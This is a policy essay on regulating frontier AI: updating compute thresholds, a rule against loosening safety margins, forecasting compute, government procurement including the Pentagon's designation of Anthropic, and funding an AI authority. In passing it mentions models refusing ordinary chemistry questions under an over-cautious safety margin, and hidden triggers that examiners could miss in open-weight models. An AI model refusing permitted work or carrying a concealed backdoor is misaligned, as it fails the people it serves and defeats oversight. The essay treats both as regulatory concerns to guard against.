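The statute can set a date by which the authority must decide whether to keep a threshold, but it must also say what happens if the authority misses that date. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency set new compute thresholds from January 2027, with the original ones staying in force until it did. Under that default, any developers who prefer the original thresholds benefit from delay. A statute could instead lower the threshold by a set fraction each year unless the authority publishes reasons to stop.

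A dangerous small model may appear before the next scheduled review. The statute could therefore require an additional review whenever a model trained with less than half the threshold compute does as well as the typical covered model on one of the authority's danger tests.

The trigger for reopening the rules has to allow for noisy tests. If an authority screens 40 harmless small models and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms per round. Repeating every positive test cuts the expected number to 0.1 if the errors are independent. The repeat might take a week, but that delay is worth accepting to avoid reopening the rules by mistake.

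The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. American export controls show why a delegated power of this kind has to cover the unit of measurement as well as the number. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the unit stopped being a useful measure of a computer's power, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

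American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to state clearly what the agency may update. If the statute let the agency update only "the quantity of training compute", the agency might be unable to switch to a capability test later.

Delegation does not guarantee speed either. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the normal American procedure for a significant rule: up to 90 days for the White House to review the proposal, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for review of the final version. These steps can take 240 days, not counting drafting. If the compute needed for a given ability fell fivefold each year, it would drop to about a third of its original level over those 240 days.

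A new reporting form needs separate approval, which Mark and Scher say can take up to 208 days. The steps they list add up to 268 days once the budget office's 60-day review is included. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures, but that would also remove the public's chance to spot a bad rule. A better compromise would be for the authority to consult fully on a formula for changing the threshold, and then apply it each year with only a short period for corrections.

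### The rule that safety margins may not fall

ARI's rule allows technical requirements, but not the margin of safety, to loosen from one review cycle to the next. The blueprint does not specify how long a cycle lasts. The compute threshold would also have a fixed review cycle. The statute would list five kinds of risk, and the regulator could add others but could not remove the original five.

A regulator can reduce a requirement when testing methods improve, but it must keep the same margin. Suppose a standard requires 200 hours of expert attacks on a model's safeguards, and examiners believe that a model which survives them has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the risk limit. If a new automated method gives the same assurance in 20 hours, the regulator can cut the requirement to 20 hours, but it cannot accept a 2% chance of exceeding the limit.

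The rule protects the regulator from pressure to lower the margin. At every review, some developer will argue that a foreign competitor faces weaker rules, and a regulator free to make a small concession each time could concede a lot over nine years. Under the rule, a developer that wants a lower margin has to persuade Congress.

Even a careful, unbiased regulator would make some of the early mistakes that the rule would lock in. Suppose the regulator estimates the right margin every year for nine years, and its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If it can only raise the margin, it ends with the highest of the nine estimates. When the errors are independent and normally distributed, that is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the right level. Models would then refuse ordinary questions from people such as chemistry researchers because of one cautious estimate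 made years before.

The regulator also needs to know which figure is its minimum standard if a new test reveals that models which passed at "1%" really had a 3% chance of exceeding the limit. The statute should fix the promised margin at 1% and make the regulator tighten the requirement until models meet it.

The rule could also discourage developers from improving their safeguards. Under ARI's plan, a developer that demonstrates stronger safeguards can prompt the regulator to demand more from everyone in the next cycle. Soviet factory managers learned to avoid beating their production targets because planners would then raise them, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. A frontier developer might likewise hide a good safeguard that was expensive to run. Standing examiners inside each company, which ARI also wants, would make hiding it harder.

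On balance, the rule is a good default for the most severe dangers, where relaxing it by mistake could kill many people, but the regulator needs a way to relax it when the evidence changes. The regulator could lower a margin if evidence produced after it set the standard, by someone other than a developer, showed that the extra protection was worth very little. The reduction could expire after one cycle unless the regulator renewed it.

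### Forecasting compute

An authority that chooses a threshold without a forecast does not know how many models it will have to deal with. Electricity is a useful starting point because data centres need power connections long before they need chips. The most training compute that a group of data centres can supply in a given time is roughly:

C = (P / p) × s × u × t

A country can supply (P/p) × s × u × t FLOP of training compute, where P is the power available for training, p is the power each chip needs (including its share of servers and cooling), s is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u is utilisation and t is time in seconds. With 180 megawatts available for training, a country's data centres can run about 129,000 H100 chips at about 1.4 kilowatts each. At 50% utilisation, those chips supply 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, enough for 4 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or 49 runs of 10²⁵.

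This is a ceiling, since most runs will be smaller or will fail. To turn it into a forecast, the authority would need data-centre operators to report, perhaps every six months:

- the power they have now and have contracted for over the next two years;
- the number and type of AI chips installed and on order, with delivery dates;
- the share of capacity that went to training, as opposed to running finished models for customers;
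- the largest group of chips connected closely enough to train one model;
- any customer that has reserved enough capacity to pass the threshold.

Orders tend to overstate how much capacity will arrive, because power connections are late and developers may reserve capacity from several operators for the same run. The authority would have to discount orders using its record of past delays. It would also have to require only one party, the owner or the tenant, to report each chip, or it would count some chips twice. Operators will want their figures kept confidential, so the authority can publish national totals instead.

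A British authority would receive no filings from data centres abroad, so it would also have to ask developers that sell in Britain for their training plans, or exchange forecasts with other governments.

The authority also has to make its own measurements of algorithmic progress, because Ball's figure is an average that may not apply to the abilities it cares about. It could give every new model the same test of an ability and record the smallest amount of training compute used by any model that passes. If that amount falls from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, training for that ability has become four times as efficient.

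Governments also own some AI computing power. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the H100's peak speed. If it did nothing else and ran at 50% utilisation, it could train a 10²⁵ FLOP model in about six weeks and a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 14 months. It therefore cannot reproduce a frontier training run, but it is more than large enough for tests.

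Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose examiners make 10,000 attempts at hacking tasks with a model of 200 billion active parameters, and each attempt uses a million tokens. The total is 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training, so assume 10% utilisation. The test then occupies 67 chips for a week and, at $2 an hour per chip, costs about $22,000.

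The authority's plan should reserve computing capacity for tests in advance and include a right to more at short notice, because researchers will already have booked the public machines when an emergency arrives. Some developers will insist on hosting the tests themselves, but the authority still needs its own chips to test models with published weights and to check developers' results. The science department should keep responsibility for planning more public compute for universities and start-ups, because if the authority had to find customers for a new supercomputer, it would be promoting the activity it regulates. The authority should still include large training runs on public machines in its forecast and apply the same rules to them as to any others.

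### A 24-month calendar

The following calendar is for a British authority that starts with a notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. As of month 3, the least compute used to train a model that can find serious software flaws is 10²⁵ FLOP. The authority has measured a fivefold yearly gain in compute efficiency, so it expects this figure to fall to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by month 9 and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by month 15.

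| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre operators and developers file their returns |
| 2 | The authority publishes a forecast, with a range for the number of covered training runs |
| 3 | It proposes a threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and opens an eight-week consultation |
| 5 | The consultation closes |
| 7 | The authority publishes its decision, and the minister lays the rule before Parliament for 40 days |
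| 8 | **The jump:** a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP passes the software-flaw test, seven months early. The authority repeats the test, designates the model and sets an interim threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ for six months |
| 9 | The rule from month 7 takes effect but makes no difference while the lower interim threshold applies. A 30-day consultation opens on making the interim threshold permanent |
| 11 | The minister lays the replacement rule |
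| 13 | The replacement takes effect, and operators and developers file new returns |
| 14 | The authority publishes a new forecast and reports on its first-year targets |
| 18 | Fixed review: have models just above 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP turned out to be dangerous? |
| 19–23 | If not, the authority consults on a higher threshold and the minister lays it |
| 24 | The authority publishes its next plan and compares both forecasts with what happened |

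The two months between consultation and decision are realistic for a simple change. Ofcom closed a consultation on updating its documents to cover new priority offences on 24 April 2026 and published its decisions on 25 June. Bigger changes take longer. Ofcom proposed a larger set of online protections in June 2025 and planned to decide on them in autumn 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. An authority that combined its threshold change with a rewrite of its safety standards could easily still be consulting in month 18.

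Without the interim power, the authority would have had to either withdraw its rule in month 8 or let it take effect when it was already too weak. The interim threshold gives the authority time but covers many more models. If the country has the 180 megawatts of training capacity in the earlier example, the ceiling rises from 49 runs a quarter at 10²⁵ FLOP to 247 at 2 × 10²⁴, too many for the authority to examine in depth.

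The authority could give each model a screening test a tenth the size of the full hacking test and examine only the models that do well. Even at the ceiling, screening would occupy about 130 public chips all quarter, so a reservation of 500 would leave room for full tests.

Raising the threshold in month 18 frees some models from oversight, and a campaigner could argue in court that this lowers the margin of safety and so breaks ARI's rule. A statute that adopts the rule should say whether it covers thresholds. The rule probably should not cover them, because an authority that can never raise a threshold will hesitate to lower one in an emergency.

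Parliamentary recesses could also delay the timetable. The 40 days for Ofcom's statement did not count long recesses, and the summer recess usually lasts about six weeks. If the recess began in month 12, the replacement rule could take effect a week or two after the interim threshold had lapsed, and a developer could start a training run in between without notifying anyone. To prevent this gap, the interim threshold could stay in force until the 40 days end, provided that the minister had laid the replacement before Parliament on time.

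## Using public purchasing to make standards count

A government can also use a procurement lever, which means requiring suppliers to meet a safety standard as a condition of its contracts. This is easier to introduce than a licence because it often needs no new statute. It is also weaker, because a developer that dislikes the condition can turn down the contract.

### From standard to contract

Suppose a health service wants an AI model to summarise patients' records. A purchasing condition would work in four steps:

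1. The authority writes a standard, for example on protecting model weights from theft and refusing help with biological weapons.
2. Examiners test the developer and its model against the standard. If both pass, the authority issues a certificate with an expiry date.
3. The health service asks for the certificate in its tender and rejects bidders without one. The contract obliges the supplier to keep the certificate valid, report changes to the model and pass the same terms on to subcontractors.
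4. If the supplier loses the certificate, the health service gives it a fixed time to correct the fault and then ends the contract. After a serious breach, the government can exclude the supplier from other contracts for some years.

Ending the contract is the hard part, because the health service needs another model to put in its place.

The closest precedent is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has approved cloud services for US agencies since 2011. Services must meet security controls written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity and about 400 for the highest level. An accredited private assessor checks the service, one agency authorises it, and other agencies can reuse that approval. The provider must then keep sending evidence, including monthly vulnerability scans.

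Approval has often taken a year or more. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported cost estimates from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, said in 2025 that it had cut its own review from over a year to about five weeks. Claude received approval at the highest level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon separately took 18 months to vet Anthropic for top secret work.

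A year is too long to spend certifying a frontier model, since its developer may have replaced it by then. An AI authority could instead certify the developer's security and testing procedures for, say, two years and run a short test on each new model.

Some federal agencies also bypassed FedRAMP. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found that 15 of 24 large agencies did not always use the programme, and one of them was using 90 cloud services without FedRAMP approval. A certificate has little effect if buyers can quietly ignore it, so the authority should publish every waiver.

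Many cloud companies met the standard by building a separate version for government, and AI developers do something similar. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. One reason for the difference is that the commercial model can refuse an agency's prompts, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025. But certifying a government version provides little information about the model everybody else uses. Purchasing conditions will benefit the public more if they cover measures a company can hardly take for one customer alone, such as securing its weights or testing every model before release.

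### The legal hooks in Britain and the United States

In Britain the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets ministers publish a National Procurement Policy Statement that public buyers must have regard to. Ministers could add a preference for certified frontier models without a new act, although Parliament could reject the revised statement. Buyers need only have regard to the statement, so a hospital could still choose an uncertified model. A buyer that requires a particular qualification must also accept equivalents, so it might have to accept a foreign certificate.

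Under the act, buyers must exclude a supplier on mandatory grounds, such as certain criminal convictions, and may exclude one on discretionary grounds, such as a serious breach of an earlier contract, professional misconduct or a threat to national security. Neither set includes unsafe AI. A developer that released a dangerous model to the public but kept all its promises to government might therefore remain eligible, unless an AI statute added a ground.

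A minister can also put a supplier on a central debarment list after an investigation. The supplier gets eight working days' notice, during which it can ask a court to suspend the entry, and it can appeal afterwards. In national security cases the minister can limit the ban to certain kinds of contract. These are sensible protections for an AI statute to copy.

American rules on buying AI come mostly from the White House. An April 2025 memorandum from its budget office told agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor, and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A second memorandum, in December 2025, required contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It carried out an executive order under which a vendor that breaks those terms may have to pay the cost of removing its model. Neither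 memorandum requires a test for catastrophic risk as a condition of sale.

In January 2026, by contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". This clause restricts the limits a developer can place on its customer, and it led to the most serious test so far of what a government can do with its purchasing power.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

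The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025 under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

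On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Two formal designations followed under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

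| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law describes | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
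| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | A response to failed contract negotiations |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Pentagon had relied on a single four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not do either once the Pentagon had installed a model. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

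The appeals court had earlier declined to suspend the second designation, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). To uphold the designation, it was enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and could do so again in a later version.

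The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that two standard contract clauses may require contractors and subcontractors to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if told to. Whether this covers a contractor's general office software depends on the case.

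Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse predicted that it would rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

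### Where buying ends and punishment begins

Both sides in the case agree that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

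The broadest measures are hard to explain as anything but punishment. The president's ban covered agencies that do no national security work, and Hegseth's ban extended to contractors' private business. On 2 March, Michael wrote the memorandum in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The narrower exclusion is more defensible. An army has good reason not to depend on a supplier that keeps control over certain uses. But OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' terms may differ in wording or in who interprets them, but the subject of Anthropic's limits cannot fully explain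 the exclusion.

Judge Lin distinguished between contractual and sovereign power, and drafters can use that distinction. The government exercises contractual power when it ends a contract or picks another supplier. It exercises sovereign power, which needs much stronger legal grounds, when it makes a public example of a company to deter others or tells third parties not to trade with that company. A purchasing condition can reasonably cover how a supplier secures and tests all its models, but it should not extend to what the government's other contractors do in unrelated work.

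In court, the Justice Department retreated to roughly this position on the first designation. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the department said contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. Contractors had no such assurance in February, when many began reviewing their ties to Anthropic.

Procedural safeguards did little at the time. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed none. According to Anthropic's petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the appeals court in the other case treated procedural gaps as harmless because a fuller process would not have changed the secretary's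 decision. That reasoning benefits an official who has already made up his mind. An AI statute could keep an exclusion from taking effect until the buyer has given the supplier notice and reasons and heard its response, while allowing a short suspension in emergencies.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries that the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. It could also cover a developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests because a safety authority told it to. The developer would then be a supply chain risk to another part of the same government because it followed the authority's standard. The statute should state that complying with the authority's standards is never a ground for exclusion. A department that needed a model without a particular safeguard could ask the authority for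 a version for that use only.

### Chinese models with published weights

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record reported their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They also want the government to support American open models.

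An advantage of purchasing rules is that a government can decide which AI models its contractors run, even when it has no power over the developer. The rules would bind the contractor, because a developer that has only published a model file has signed no contract.

Enforcement would be difficult because a software company might adapt a Chinese model, rename it and sell it inside a coding tool, and the contractor using the tool might never know. The rule would need to define how much adaptation makes a new model and require suppliers to disclose which models they built on.

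Congress would also have to decide whether to ban models based on their origin or their test results. Running a downloaded model on an American server does not in itself send data to China, so the usual worry about foreign cloud services mostly doesn't apply. Hidden triggers are a better reason to ban models by origin, because examiners could easily miss them. But the same argument applies to any open model whose training data nobody has inspected. A test and a disclosure rule seem sufficient for ordinary office work, while a ban makes more sense for weapons or power grids.

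Since 2020, a law Congress passed against Huawei and other Chinese suppliers has generally barred agencies from contracting with companies that use the suppliers' equipment as a substantial part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. Hegseth tried to impose a similar boycott on Anthropic in a social media post. The legislature should decide whether a government can use its contracts to reshape private business this much. The executive is already using supply chain powers against another AI company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026).

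### How much leverage a government has

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and other leading developers received awards of the same size. Spread evenly, that is at most $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. The largest possible share from this agreement therefore fell in a year:

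25 / 1,400 ≈ 1.8%

25 / 17,000 ≈ 0.15%

At its 2026 revenue rate, the company takes in $200 million in about 26 hours. The $200 million is a ceiling, so the Pentagon may spend much less.

Contracts of this size can persuade developers to meet cheap conditions, but not expensive ones. If a certificate costs $2 million, a developer will probably get one to keep a contract worth up to $100 million a year. But if a standard delayed a new model by six weeks, and the model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $390 million in sales. That is nearly four times the most the defence agreement could pay in a year, so a developer focused on money would give up the agreement.

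Indirect leverage is larger. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $3 billion, the loss would be 30 times the yearly value of the defence agreement. Anthropic had an incentive to give a high figure, and its estimate included the boycott that the government could not defend in court. Still, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the bans, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

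The narrower designation seems to have done less damage. It was in force when Anthropic went public in November, valued at almost $2 trillion, a figure Freedom Bunker also gave. Investors evidently did not expect the loss of defence work to ruin the company.

Private buyers can add to a government's leverage without being ordered to. Security executives told TechTarget that taking part in the June order's voluntary review could become a sign of trustworthiness that corporate customers look for, and in time an unofficial requirement. Some of these executives sell security services, so they may overestimate how much customers care. Regulated industries are a more dependable source of leverage. A financial regulator could expect banks to use certified models for important services or explain why they had not. It should do this under its existing powers and after consultation, because an informal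 hint to every bank would amount to a regulation that nobody could challenge.

Purchasing conditions don't affect a developer that neither wants public customers nor sells to companies that have them. A laboratory that keeps its strongest model for internal research, for example, has no sales of that model to lose. Purchasing conditions can support an authority's legal powers over such companies but cannot replace those powers.

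### Conditions on publicly funded compute

Governments can also attach conditions to the computing time they give away, as the United States has done with grants and land. American grants for chip factories bar recipients from major expansions of chip production in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the whole grant after a breach. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, with conditions on laboratory security and on government evaluation of the models. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

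A public supercomputer such as Isambard-AI offers more control than a grant, because its operator can stop a training run. The access agreement could require users to:

- tell the authority about any run expected to pass a set amount of compute;
- protect the weights while they are on the machine;
- let examiners test the model before copying its weights elsewhere or publishing them.

The last condition is the most useful, because the operator loses physical control of the model once the developer has a copy. It has to cover the intermediate versions that developers save during training, or a developer could take a nearly finished model and complete it elsewhere.

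Afterwards the government can rely only on the contract. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on Isambard-AI is worth about $11 million at commercial prices. A company might be willing to repay that to publish a valuable model early, so the penalty should include losing access to public compute and grants for several years. $11 million is trivial for the largest developers, so these conditions matter mainly for universities and start-ups. Projects well below the thresholds should face almost none of them.

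### Who should control the conditions

| | Authority sets the conditions | Authority only certifies | Authority advises the purchasing department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which contracts need a certificate | The authority | Legislature or purchasing department | Purchasing department |
| Who decides whether a model passes | The authority | The authority | The buyer, after hearing the authority |
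| Main strength | Every buyer applies the same rule | The authority's findings stay separate from price and delivery | Buyers can respond to their own needs |
| Main weakness | The authority gets the blame when a service has no supplier | Buyers may not ask for the certificate | Buyers may ignore unwelcome advice |

If the authority sets the purchasing conditions, it can use them to obtain things the legislature never empowered it to order. A developer might agree to a six-month delay to protect its contracts, even though no statute authorizes the demand and there is no decision to appeal. If the authority only advises, however, a department that has already chosen its supplier can easily overrule it.

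Certification is the best default, provided that the legislature decides which contracts require a certificate. A purchasing department could grant a waiver, but it would have to publish its reasons and set an end date. Waivers for intelligence work would follow a confidential version of this process. Advice is still useful when the authority learns of a danger that its standard does not cover.

This arrangement also helps when one minister is both customer and overseer. The director of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, decides which models the June order covers. The Pentagon also buys models and is in a court dispute with one of their developers. In Britain, the science department houses both the AI Security Institute and the Government Digital Service, which builds digital tools for public services.

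A minister who both oversees models and buys them has reasons to be too lenient and reasons to be too harsh. Suppose a department uses a model to help pay benefits, and examiners find a serious fault in it. The minister should suspend the model, but would then have to explain late payments to claimants. Replacing it could take months; the Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. The minister might therefore ask the examiners to look again.

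During a price negotiation, the buyer may instead be tempted to hint that certification could be slow, since that might win a discount. A military customer may also want to remove safeguards that the overseer ought to defend.

A statute can reduce the conflict by giving purchasing and oversight to different ministers and barring procurement staff from contacting examiners about a pending certificate. The authority should finish its assessment before price negotiations begin and apply the same certificate to public and private customers. Departments that depend heavily on one model should also keep a second certified supplier ready. This costs more every year, but ministers who can switch suppliers within days have less reason to resist a bad finding.

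## Paying for the authority, staffing it and using outside examiners

An authority needs examiners to certify or stop a model, and the existing bodies have few. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a loan from a government technology fund brings this year's total to about $15 million.

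FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft of the act included $100 million a year for CAISI. The separate CAISI bill provides only $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but a House rule stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Even if a bill authorised $100 million, Congress would still have to appropriate the money before CAISI could spend it.

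The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, not counting the extra £120 million promised in October, and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In New York, large AI developers are to share the costs of the new office under the RAISE Act, the state's 2025 frontier AI law. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, recovers its own running costs in a similar way from the banks and insurers it supervises.

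### Who can cut the money

| Funding | Example | Who can cut it | What the payer may expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | CAISI, $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Congress and the president, every year | Support for the government's current priorities |
| Industry levy | UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), about £780 million in 2025–26 | The FCA's own board, or Parliament by changing the law | Low costs and a say in the budget |
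| Fee per review | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), about $4.7 million for a major new drug application in fiscal 2026 | Congress, which renews the fees every five years | A quick answer |
| Mixed | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about $940 million in fiscal 2025, more than four-fifths of it from fees | Congress, which still votes the total | Fewer billed hours |

Annual appropriations keep the authority answerable to elected politicians, but a budget dispute can interrupt its work. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 Congress was deadlocked ahead of an 11 December deadline and a government shutdown was possible. The shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the review period in the June executive order.

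Charging the industry does not always avoid this problem. The NRC bills companies for its reviews, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025, but it can spend the money only after Congress passes the yearly energy and water bill. Congress also ordered a discount of more than half for companies developing advanced reactors. The discount may be good energy policy, but it shows that legislators can use fees to favour part of an industry.

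The FCA has more protection because its board sets the fees after consulting the firms that pay them. An American copy would have less protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly budget. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum it could draw, and the bureau's acting head, chosen by the president, declined to request the next instalment. After *Slaughter*, a president could appoint someone who would do the same at an AI authority.

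Per-review fees suit drugs better than AI models. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine without applying, whereas AI developers can use a model internally for months and pay nothing. They could also save fees by bundling several changes into one large release, which would be harder to test. A levy avoids both problems because developers owe it whether or not they release anything.

The main danger of a levy is that an AI authority might have only six firms paying it, and would depend on each of them for its funding. The FCA can annoy any one firm without putting its budget at risk because it spreads its costs over about 42,000.

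### A levy for 300 specialists

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement, gives a realistic basis for estimating British salaries. A fairly senior researcher earns £105,000 to £115,000, made up of a base salary of £61,620 and a technical allowance. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. A specialist earning £110,000 therefore costs about £143,600 a year, including the pension contribution and employer's national insurance.

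The other figures below are assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | £ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 specialists | £143,600 each | 43.1 |
| 120 support staff | £75,000 each | 9.0 |
| Chips for testing | 500, rented all year at £1.50 an hour | 6.6 |
| Trials with volunteers and outside experts | 40 at £300,000 each | 12.0 |
| Secure offices and equipment | £20,000 per employee | 8.4 |
| **Total** | | **79.1** |

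Six developers splitting this equally would each pay £13.2 million. Anthropic takes in that much in a little over two hours at its 2026 revenue rate.

An equal split would be harder on a smaller developer. With revenue of £1 billion, it would pay 1.3% of its income. The authority could instead divide a quarter of the cost equally and the rest by revenue:

Levy = L/24 + ¾ × L × (R / T)

Here L is the total cost, R is the developer's revenue and T is the combined revenue of all six developers. Suppose T is £100 billion, the largest developer earns half of it and the smallest earns £1 billion. The largest would pay £33 million and the smallest £3.9 million.

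That is fairer, but the authority would get 42% of its budget from one company. If that company stopped selling in Britain, or refused to pay while it challenged the levy in court, the authority would have to lay people off. The authority should hold a reserve of about six months' spending, and a government fund should collect the levy and pay the authority on fixed dates. The legislature could approve the total for three years at a time, so that developers and ministers have fewer chances to bargain over it while cases are pending.

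A regulator should not accept model credits as payment in kind from the developers it regulates, because a developer could decline to renew them after an unwelcome finding. It should instead have a legal right to use the models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for detecting biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That gift seems reasonable because the laboratory does not regulate either company.

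### Hiring examiners and letting them leave

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office, hiring under ordinary public-service rules, offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers could earn more than $1 million. Hiring took months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two employees left for the British institute.

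The European Commission expects to recruit about 40 more enforcement staff during 2027 if the budget allows, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Recruits must be EU citizens, and their contracts start at one year and can run to at most six. A report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

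Britain's institute pays above the standard scale through its technical allowance, which nearly doubles the base salary at the top grade. It can also hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. In the United States, the standard federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, but Congress has let several financial regulators set their own pay. An AI statute should include the same exemption from the start, because an authority that has to ask for it later will lose its first year of recruitment.

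With a levy, the authority could afford much higher pay. If all 300 specialists earned £1 million, it would cost about £386 million a year to run, or £64 million per developer. The objection to paying this much is political, because each specialist would earn more than five times the prime minister's salary. Most recruits would probably accept much less in return for early access to every company's models, which no single developer can offer.

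Employees seconded from a developer bring current knowledge and could start quickly. But someone who expects to return to OpenAI, for example, has a reason to treat it leniently and will also learn its rivals' secrets. Secondees can safely build testing tools and train other staff. They should not work on findings about any frontier developer, because that developer would be either their employer or a competitor.

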